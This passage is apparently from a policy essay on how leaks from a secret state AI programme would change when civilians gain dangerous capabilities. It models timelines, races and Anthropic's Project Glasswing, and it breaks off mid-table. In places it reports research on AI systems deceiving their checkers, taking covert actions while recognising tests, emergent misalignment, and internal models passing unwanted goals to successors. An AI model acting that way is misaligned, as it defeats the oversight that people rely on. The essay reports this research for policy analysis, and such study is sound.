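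The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction. MIRI estimated how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, which is relevant because civilians behind a state programme would be trying to match what it had already achieved. For each level, MIRI fitted a line through the most efficient models from 2023 to 2025. The median line implies a 16-fold fall each year and a weighted average implies 60-fold, though MIRI's overall expectation for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter on the forum version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, considered the result an overestimate.

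| Estimate of *r* | Value | Years saved by a tenfold insight | Years saved if half the gain transfers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 study | 3 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Best guess in Epoch AI's article | 10 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| MIRI's overall expectation | 20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| MIRI's highest | 60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The values of *r* differ by a factor of 20, but the time saved differs by only about a factor of two. When progress is faster, a leak of fixed size saves less time, because civilians would soon have made up the difference themselves.

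This reverses if all of the programme's knowledge leaks. If the programme leads by *L* years in algorithms, *k* is *r<sup>L</sup>*, and a complete leak saves civilians *L × ln r / (ln g + ln r)* years. With a one-year lead, the leak saves them 0.41 years if *r* is 3 and 0.65 years if *r* is 20.

### Why civilians might get only part of the gain

The last column of the table assumes that half the gain transfers on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold improvement for the state becomes a 3.2-fold improvement for civilians. Some evidence suggests that losses of this size are realistic.

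Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with old and new methods and compared how much computing each needed. Their most important comparison was between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the earlier LSTM. Epoch AI reads the results as showing that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A state training at the larger scale would have gained a factor of 26 in efficiency, while a recipient with a thirtieth of the state's computing power would have gained a factor of 6.3, or about 56% of the state's gain on a logarithmic scale.

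Gundlach and colleagues used tiny experiments to draw conclusions about models with around a million times as much computing power, so the scaling pattern might not hold. Most of the other improvements they tested helped equally at every scale, but they were small, adding up to less than a tenfold gain. A leaked tweak might therefore keep its full benefit at another scale and still save only weeks.

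The gains from different insights also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from all the improvements gave a predicted factor of 21.7, but together they achieved only 7.9. A company that already has good methods would therefore probably gain less from a leaked method than the state did.

The formula also leaves out rediscovery, which can eliminate the time saved. Suppose an insight leaks in 2031, civilians would have found it themselves in 2032, and even with the insight they need until 2035 to reach some capability. The leak doesn't bring that capability sooner unless they use the extra year with the insight to build on it.

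Slower growth in computing power would have the opposite effect. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which they can't do indefinitely. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If *g* fell to 2.5 with *r* at 3, a tenfold insight would save 1.14 years, because civilians would need longer to get the same improvement from new chips.

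### Which dates would move

If the state already has a capability, a leak can only make that capability reach civilians and become widely available sooner. But a programme would always be working towards something that doesn't exist yet, and a leak today could cause that next capability to be developed sooner.

Spillover could bring dangerous capabilities sooner by letting a company overtake a state programme. A state with ten times the algorithmic efficiency of a company but a quarter of its chips has 2.5 times its effective compute. Once the method leaks, the company has four times the state's effective compute and will probably reach the next capability first. Private companies own most of the chips now, so a state programme could easily be in this position.

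A leak could also speed up the state's own progress. A state that is two years from its next capability at the growth rates above needs 15<sup>2</sup>, or 225, times its present effective compute. If civilians publish improvements to the leaked method and the state adopts them, its *r* might rise from 3 to 4, and it would reach the capability in 22 months. If it instead reacts to losing its lead by buying more chips, and *g* rises from 5 to 8, it would take 20 months. With both changes it would take 19 months.

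The state might instead respond to a leak by tightening security. If its researchers could no longer discuss their work across teams and *r* fell to 2.5, the same capability would take 26 months. These examples use invented growth rates, but they suggest that reactions to a leak would typically move the capability's first arrival by months.

### More actors, and stronger ones

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the actors who were already ahead advance further.

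Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover new capabilities first, dangerous ones included, and that others will follow as costs fall. They were describing gradual progress, but a leak works in the same way, as one sudden step. Suppose that a capability needs 1,000 units of effective compute. Two companies are growing at the usual rates (*g* = 5, *r* = 3), while a university group has a fixed budget and gains computing power only as chips improve (*g* = 1.49). A tenfold insight then leaks to all of them:

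| Civilian actor | Units today | Arrival without the leak | Arrival with the leak | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading company | 300 | 5 months | At once | 5 months |
| Second company | 50 | 13 months | 3 months | 10 months |
| University group | 1 | 55 months | 37 months | 18 months |

These figures leave out the time it takes to learn the method and train a model. On the day of the leak, only one new actor gets the capability. The university group saves the most time, because its own progress is slow, but it still has to wait three years. If it could use only half the gain, it would save about nine months.

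The leading company also ends up with 3,000 units, three times what this capability requires, and may find further capabilities that no civilian has had before. The most immediate result of leaked training methods is therefore that the largest companies become more capable, and a government that worried only about terrorists and small groups would miss this.

The leaders' advantage would last only while further improvement is useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits. It passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left better-funded developers little to gain. A dangerous capability could have a similar ceiling. Once a model can give a novice all the help needed to make a particular weapon, a model ten times better adds little, and everyone who reaches that level is about equally dangerous.

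Some capabilities don't need much computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did, so if the method for a similar tool leaked, the biggest spenders would have little head start.

### What competition does to caution

The analysis so far has treated growth rates as fixed, but people partly choose them. A team that learns a competitor is close may hurry, and may skip safety work to save time. Several formal models describe this choice. They help to show under what conditions a leak would make the first arrival more dangerous, though they don't predict dates.

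Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model *n* teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a precaution level *s* from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at *1 − e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. Each team takes the precautions that are best for it given what the others are doing. If the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster is

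*1 − µ / (e × n)*

or zero if *µ* is at least *e × n*. More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. A larger *µ* lowers it, because skill then decides more of the race and cutting corners decides less.

Armstrong and colleagues give corresponding formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

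| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The direction of each change is informative, but the percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. A leak that brings a new competitor into the race raises *n*. A leak that gives every team the same method makes their capabilities more alike, which is similar to lowering *µ*. For two fully hostile teams that know their own capability, halving *µ* raises the risk from 67% to 83%. More teams can lower the risk only when *µ* is high and capabilities are private. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak.

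Enmity can be as important as the number of teams. Five half-hostile teams that know everyone's capability run the same 67% risk as two fully hostile teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries as one way to reduce enmity. Theft would probably increase it, so a technical secret could lower the risk if a state published it but raise it if a rival stole it.

The conclusion that ignorance is safest depends heavily on one assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax it. In their model of two states, the state with performance *k*<sub>1</sub> beats the one with *k*<sub>2</sub> with probability

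*e<sup>mk₁</sup> / (e<sup>mk₁</sup> + e<sup>mk₂</sup>)*

Here *e* is the usual mathematical constant, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and more than 99% of the time if *m* is 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when luck plays a large part in a race between two states, the race is safer if both know each other's capability than if each knows only its own. States that discover a wide gap compete less, and this outweighs the danger that states that discover a narrow gap will abandon caution. Knowing each other's capability is more dangerous only when small leads are highly decisive. They note that Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. A timely leak revealing Germany's weakness might have slowed that race.

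Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser of the race can cause a disaster too. The greater the loser's influence on safety compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit, so each does too little. This version is the closest to a world with spillover, because several actors could use the technology.

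According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), if two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind won't use a risky technology until it has caught up. In those cases, helping it catch up would bring the danger sooner. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that earlier work by Stafford's team found that a wide gap between the states lowers risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. This implies that sharing technology could make a bitter rivalry safer, since a state far behind a hated rival has the most reason to gamble, though governments are least willing to share with such rivals.

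Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considers how openness affects the time a leading developer can spend on safety. A leader that is 18 months ahead can spend up to that long and still finish first. If a leaked insight saves its competitor ten months, the leader has eight months left. Bostrom worries that openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities would make the final stage of a race too close for the leader to take any safety measure that causes delay. He thinks openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals is probably beneficial.

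Bostrom's argument relies on the leader using its lead to improve safety. A state programme might instead use it to get further ahead, or might refuse to slow down because it can't tell how far behind the others are. In either case, a leak would remove a chance to be cautious that the state would not have taken. The argument is stronger for a programme that has committed in advance to stop at certain warning signs, because a shrinking lead would put pressure on it to break that commitment.

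### When governments can see a route

An existence proof doesn't improve anyone's algorithms, so its *k* is 1 and the formula gives no time saved. It can still bring dangerous capabilities sooner if others respond by spending more, which raises *g*.

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, describe how AGI research could accelerate suddenly. Money speeds up research only when people can divide the remaining work into clear problems and attack them in parallel. They argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. By 1942 scientists knew what the problems were, and money helped a great deal. They call the equivalent stage for AGI a runway. A government that sees one might spend 0.4% of GDP a year, as the United States did at the peak of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, and other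 governments might start their own projects at once for fear of coming second.

A secret programme could reveal such a route without losing any technical documents. Levin and Maas list unexplained government funding for private AI companies among the signs outsiders should watch for. Such funding could also be a false signal. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year pursuing something like AGI, when nobody had any idea how to build it. A rumour that a rival had found the route might start a race even if the rival was mistaken too.

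There was much more room for a sudden surge in 2020 than there is now. Levin and Maas estimated that a sprint of this kind would cost about $80 billion a year, when no AI laboratory had even a few billion. Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI puts the whole industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion. An extra $80 billion would triple the computing budget of a company like Anthropic but add only about 8% to the industry's total.

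Large data centres take about two years to build, so an alarmed government that wanted results sooner would have to take over existing chips. Frontier laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. A leak could therefore lead a government to quickly concentrate computing power in one project, even if the total supply barely changed.

### Sooner than what?

If research leaks from a secret state programme, civilians may reach a capability sooner than if the research had stayed secret, but later than if the programme had never existed.

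Suppose that civilians would need three years to reach some capability without a state programme. A programme beside an open industry takes some of its researchers and chips, so *g* falls to 4 and *r* to 2.5, although military money can also stimulate private research, which would soften the effect. A programme that absorbs the leading companies leaves civilians with much less, so *g* falls to 2 and *r* to 1.5. The sizes of these reductions are guesses, but both rates should fall together, because the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale.

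| World | Civilian arrival without a leak | Civilian arrival if a tenfold insight leaks now | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No programme | 36 months | No secrets to leak | None |
| Programme beside an open industry | 42 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| Programme that has absorbed the industry | 89 months | 64 months | 25 months |

The leak saves civilians the most time after the state has absorbed the industry, but they still reach dangerous capabilities 28 months later than they would have without the programme. With an open industry beside the programme, the leak lets them reach those capabilities six months earlier than with no programme. If a programme leaves civilian research mostly intact, a leak is therefore more likely to give civilians dangerous capabilities sooner than if the programme had never existed.

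A state programme that absorbed the AI industry could bring dangerous capabilities sooner even if nothing leaked. If it combined the chips of three equally large companies, it would have three times the computing power of any one of them, a gain of about five months at the usual growth rates. Secrecy and the end of competition between laboratories might cancel that gain.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with private development under little government intervention. They rate the risk of misuse as low under the national project and high under private development, mainly because companies would release capable models openly. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both, and consider war and authoritarian rule more likely under the national project. They work at MIRI and want an international halt to frontier AI, so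 they have little reason to favour either option. Their ratings are judgements, though, and the low rating for misuse assumes that the project keeps its secrets.

The calculations above don't cover stolen weights. In the last row of the table, civilians wouldn't reach the capability on their own for 89 months, but they could have it as soon as someone stole the model and passed it on. If pooling the chips allowed the state to finish after 31 months, a theft on that day would give civilians the capability five months earlier than if the programme had never existed. If the thief published the weights, many actors would have it at once, without the usual open-weight lag.

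## The case that civilian access makes advanced AI safer

Getting a capability to civilians sooner is harmful only if they do more damage than good with the extra time. Many researchers think the good could outweigh the damage. Outsiders could find faults in the systems, repair the things attackers would target, keep a small group from monopolising the technology, and use it for medicine and science.

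Civilians can have access without anyone publishing model weights, so an argument for civilian access is not necessarily an argument for open release. A government could show its test results to inspectors, let cleared researchers query a model, or allow a company to sell supervised use of it. The government could later end any of these arrangements, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

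### Outside researchers and the faults insiders miss

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He wrote mainly about companies, but he expected the White House to be in on the secret. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An advanced AI system could have faults that lead it to deceive the people checking it. Once they trust the system with important work, one such fault could be catastrophic.
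2. In a secret project, a few dozen people would look for these faults, and a similarly small group of leaders would decide which warnings to take seriously.
3. Outside researchers with access to the system would find faults that the insiders miss.
4. Their help would reduce the danger by more than disclosure would increase it.

If all four are true, training AGI in secret is more dangerous than training it with outsiders watching.

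Kokotajlo would have companies report how capable their best internal models are, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to those models without releasing the weights, publish their reasons for believing the models are safe, and let employees criticise those reasons in public. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to work on safety. He used to oppose openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they will race as hard as they can anyway, and that Chinese intelligence will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He isn't confident in this.

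A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret* objected that these measures could greatly speed up rivals. Published results would point them towards the right research, help them raise money, and let them train their own models on the answers. Kokotajlo's point about Chinese intelligence doesn't fully answer the objection, because the commenter was thinking of other American companies, which probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos.

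Rivals would learn from capability scores only that such capabilities are possible. Access to the model is riskier because it could speed up their work more. If 10,000 researchers each asked 50 questions a day, they would collect 125 million answers in 250 working days. A rival who obtained 1% of those would have 1.25 million examples to train on, while the same share from a programme with 300 users would be 37,500. Tighter limits on each researcher would reduce the number, and the commenter who raised the objection later suggested having people audit about 0.1% of the conversations.

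The evidence that outsiders find important faults is fairly good. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions, about a fifth of the time on a selected set. They called this effect emergent misalignment. They used a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells, so they didn't need the model's weights. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, who needed weights to study the cause, reproduced the effect in small open-weight models. They found a pattern of internal activity that they could suppress to remove most of the bad behaviour.

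Some research requires the developer's help. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from taking covert actions. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Outsiders with an ordinary account could not have run this experiment because they could not retrain o3 or read its full reasoning.

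By 2026, access to AI models had become a constant concern for safety researchers. *Model access for third-parties* (2026), a forum post, describes a growing gap between the models available to company employees and those available to outside safety researchers. The gap could matter more once AI does much of the research. In one forecast the post cites, the best internal model makes software research 84 times as fast in early 2029, while a model six months older makes it only 3.3 times as fast. The forecast is speculative, and the post warns that these figures probably overstate the gap because most outsiders work on problems where AI helps less.

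Researchers who commented on the post gave more immediate examples. Filters meant to stop hacking had blocked work on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely when nobody is sure it can be trusted. Apollo had no access to a version of Anthropic's Fable model without the filters that block questions about AI research. METR, a nonprofit that measures dangerous AI abilities, did get a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for its pre-release evaluation. Open-weight models would not have directly solved these problems, because the researchers wanted to study the most capable models, whose weights the companies had not released.

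Researchers who are granted access can lose it, which may affect what they are willing to say. With open weights, nobody can withdraw access from a researcher who publishes an embarrassing result. Some commenters thought METR might reasonably keep quiet about any special access so that other groups would not pester the companies for the same. Others replied that evaluators shouldn't make excuses on the companies' behalf.

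Having many potential reviewers also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a fault. Outsiders studied the tables in the Data Encryption Standard for fifteen years before they understood them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that its Mythos Preview model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, after the code had been public for 27 years. Another flaw had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. People are more likely to find a fault if they have the time, skill and tools to look for it.

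For a state programme, this argument mostly supports giving cleared researchers access that includes fine-tuning and a version of the model without safeguards. It also supports openly releasing smaller or older models, on which outsiders can develop their methods. However, requiring security clearances would weaken the third premise, because it would exclude many of the best researchers, and those who passed would tend to have backgrounds like those of the people already inside.

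### Time to prepare before attackers catch up

Defenders can prepare for an attack only if they know it is coming. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out that costs fall quickly enough that an ability that first required a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip within a couple of years. Keeping a fixed ability, such as help with hacking a power grid, from spreading would therefore require more and more intrusive controls and would eventually fail. Toner concludes that governments should use the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare.

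Let *F* be the date when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, *W* the date when it becomes widely available, and *D* the time that defences take to build. The defences are ready in time if

*W − F ≥ D*

Either delaying *W* or bringing *F* forward would lengthen the buffer. Toner favours both, including short delays before open release. Her examples of preparation include training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), covers the broader idea of adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

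A secret programme can eliminate the buffer, the time defenders have to prepare before a capability is widely available. Suppose a state reaches a capability in 2030, a company reaches it in 2033, and everyone can have it by 2035. Defenders have five years if the state warns them at once, but only two if it tells nobody and they first learn of the capability from the company. If someone steals the state's model in 2031 and publishes the weights before the public has heard of it, defenders have no time to prepare. The state would gain little by withholding a warning in that case, and its own hospitals and power companies would be among the targets.

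Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, particularly if several threats arrive together or if a new technique suddenly improves models that have already spread. She also doesn't think adaptation would work well against AI that acts beyond human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than they are.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has run the largest public test of this idea. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic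 promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The independent developer Simon Willison agreed with the restrictions in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 6 October it merged Glasswing into a wider scheme with three levels of access. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the least restricted level is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids, and that Anthropic and the US government vet its members together.

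Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. In wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

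Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself, and publishes the results on a dashboard. The counts from Anthropic (2026) as of 2 November cover flaws of all severities and include some that its other models found:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
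| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that candidates include every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, so the number of candidates is a poor measure of how many real flaws there are. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check.

Maintainers had patched about one reported flaw in eight. If they have fixed 629 since April, they are fixing roughly 90 a month, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 reports would take about four years. The delay could be much shorter, because many of those reports may describe trivial or already known problems that need no patch, and maintainers have had little time to patch the recent ones. But maintainers are clearly overloaded, and some asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down. Businesses that scan their own code have done better.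 Customers of a related Anthropic product used a weaker public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

Outsiders have drawn harsher conclusions. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) uses the same figure. VulnCheck, a security company, took the figure from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which Anthropic updates only in occasional batches. That may explain why the dashboard shows almost three times as many fixes. VulnCheck also found 442 entries in the public register of software flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Companies often fix flaws in their internal systems without registering them, so this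 count doesn't show that the partners found little.

The quality of the findings is also in dispute. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but that figure includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being security flaws. Those reports came from a newer service that leaves the checking to maintainers, so they are a poor test of the 94.2% figure, though they show how much work unchecked reports can cause.

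Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners has verified the largest claim. Anthropic told reporters in October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, who verified the flaws themselves, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. It has withheld most of the details because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That is a sensible reason, but the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the public is left with little more than Anthropic's word. He also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers may already have had similar tools when Glasswing began.

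It is hard to say whether Glasswing prevented attacks. Of the 442 registered flaws, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have used. This could mean most of the flaws were never very dangerous, or that maintainers fixed the dangerous ones first.

The buffer was short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By September, about five months after the announcement, Zhipu's open-weight model had reportedly caught up at building exploits. Two months later, most of the reported open-source flaws still had no patch.

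Glasswing supports the case for giving defenders early access, followed by general release once they have had time to act. It does not support immediate open release, which would have left no buffer. But early access will become harder to restrict as it expands. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and at that scale a few dishonest or careless users are almost certain to gain access.

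A state programme could run something similar, and it would have to tell the partners what its model can do. Intelligence agencies might resist, because they can no longer use a flaw against a foreign government once a partner has fixed it. A finished software patch can reach millions of machines in a day, but vaccines and stockpiles take longer, so a warning about new biological weapons would have to come much earlier.

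### Who holds the power

One argument for civilian access is that it makes a seizure of power less likely. Rulers have always needed soldiers, who can refuse to fire, officials, who can leak, and engineers, who can resign. AI that does their work could remove this check, most completely if one group had much better AI than everyone else. Secrecy makes such a gap more likely to grow and harder for others to notice. Civilian access would narrow the gap and let more people see it.

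Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, examined part of this argument in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024). They compared a single centralised project with several competing ones:

- A single project would end racing between Western companies, but it could either reduce or intensify the race with China. Pooling chips and staff might give it a comfortable lead, or it might alarm Beijing into a larger effort.
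- Its effect on security is also unclear. There would be fewer systems to protect, with more help from the government, but the project would be a more attractive target.
- It would concentrate power substantially. Several companies check each other and compete to sell their best models to the rest of society. A single project would have less reason to sell anything, so its leaders could end up with far better AI than anyone else.

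Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They hold this view with little confidence and think it is very unclear which arrangement would be better overall. They think how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are, so they would put most effort into making either arrangement go well.

Their comparison is about the number of projects, which is separate from secrecy, because a single project could publish its capabilities and sell access to its models, while five companies could each keep their best model hidden. Still, a classified state programme that absorbed the industry would combine the features they worry about, because it would have no domestic competitor and no customers to satisfy.

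Competing companies can also gain power in secret. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, examines advanced systems that developers use internally but don't release. Developers have a strong motive to use them to speed up their own AI research, and most rules and safety policies take effect only when a model reaches the public. Stix and colleagues describe two main dangers. In one, a system with unwanted goals does much of the research that creates its successors, and passes those goals on before anyone notices. In the other, a company improves its AI so quickly that it acquires enormous power while the public and the government still judge it by the products it sells.

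Stix and colleagues mostly recommend oversight. They want companies to extend their safety policies to internal use, write down who may use a system and for what, and share key information with selected outsiders such as government agencies. These measures would work against a secretive company, but with a state programme the government would be supervising itself. Legislators and courts would have to provide the oversight, and the Manhattan Project was kept secret from most of Congress. Kokotajlo thinks this could happen again. He expects that if the president already supports the project, anyone who exposes it will look like a traitor rather than a whistleblower.

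One commenter on Kokotajlo's post doubted that openness would help. The commenter argued that if the final system is far more capable than people, whoever chooses its goals will have all the power, whether or not the public is watching. Nor would a vote solve the problem, in the commenter's view, because there is no reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity. Kokotajlo accepts part of this argument. Under his proposal, the same small group would still make the decisions, and outsiders could only influence the discussion.

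The objection is strongest if one system leaps far ahead of all others within weeks. If progress takes years, the people running the project will still need chips, money, staff and legal authority for most of that time, and a public that understands what they are doing can withhold some of these. A court or newspaper with access to a good model could also examine the project's claims much faster than one without.

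The best reason for open release is concern about concentrated power, because whoever grants access can take it away. According to Anthropic, the US government issued an export control directive in June 2026 to suspend all access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The interruption was temporary, and Anthropic now offers a successor, Mythos 5.1, to vetted security teams. But it showed how quickly a government can cut off people who rely on a company's servers, whereas an open-weight model would have kept working for anyone running it themselves.

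Open weights would do less to balance power than they seem to. A government with a hundred times as many chips as its critics can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model. It could also keep its best system secret while everyone else used a published one that was six months older. Several companies that sell access, plus a legislature that exercises its right to inspect secret work, might protect people better than a single open release.

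### Medicine, science and the cost of waiting

Advanced AI could help people find drugs, run experiments and produce more with less labour. If it brings these benefits every year that people have it, each year of delay means losing some of them, and patients who would have lived will die. Restricting access is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh these losses.

AlphaFold, the protein-prediction system, shows both the benefit of civilian access and the different ways of providing it. Google DeepMind released the code of its second version in 2021 and later put more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database, which researchers around the world use. It launched AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 only through a web server that limited how many predictions people could make and which drug-like molecules they could test. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter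 of protest. DeepMind released the code that November and gave academics the weights on request, and by then other groups had begun to publish their own versions. The server was enough for many biologists, but not for people who wanted to design drugs or improve the method.

The comparison with harm is simple to write down, if not to measure. If *G* is the benefit that people lose for each year of delay, *d* is the length of the delay, *H* is the harm from a catastrophe and *p* is how much the delay reduces its probability, waiting is worthwhile when

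*p × H > d × G*

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that civilian access would save 100,000 lives a year and that a catastrophe would kill 10 million people. A one-year delay would then be justified only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If hospitals and laboratories could use the model through a supervised service while the open release was delayed, the delay might lead to only 10,000 deaths, and a reduction of more than 0.1 points would justify it. Supervised access would therefore give people most of the benefit and make it much easier to justify delaying the open release.

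Delay also has economic costs. Dean W. Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, points out that a developer earns its best margins in the short period before competitors catch up. He adds that investors are paying for huge data centres because they expect to sell to the whole world, and that nobody would build them to serve a hundred government-approved companies (quoted in Willison, 2026). A state programme could fund its research from taxes, but it would still depend on an industry that designs chips and builds data centres for civilian customers. Cutting those customers off could eventually slow the programme too.

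Enforcement is also expensive and restricts freedom. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear non-proliferation has required treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those efforts could focus on enriched uranium, which is easier to track than a file of model weights.

A government could try to give civilians the benefits of a secret model without giving them access to it. The model might design a vaccine, which a public agency could release while the model stayed classified. This could work for a few large projects that officials already know they want, but it would work badly for the many smaller uses that only a particular doctor, engineer or shopkeeper would think of. Officials might also hold back a useful discovery if publishing it would reveal how good the model had become.

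Most of these uses need only a paid service. Some users need open weights, such as a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company, or a university that can't afford the fees. A somewhat older model would often be good enough for them.

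## The case that civilian access spreads the danger

People who see spillover as a hazard argue that an older model good enough to help a hospital may also be good enough to help someone attack one. Every new holder of a dangerous capability might misuse it or have an accident with it, and nobody can recall a method or a set of weights once other people have copied it. The risk remains even if nearly all civilians are careful and well-meaning, because one exception among thousands may be enough to cause serious harm.

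### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that each holder has a chance *p* of causing serious harm in a given year, and that *N* holders act independently. The chance that at least one of them causes serious harm that year is

*1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>*

Nobody knows *p* for any real capability, so the values in the table are invented:

| Holders | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
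| --- | --- | --- | --- |
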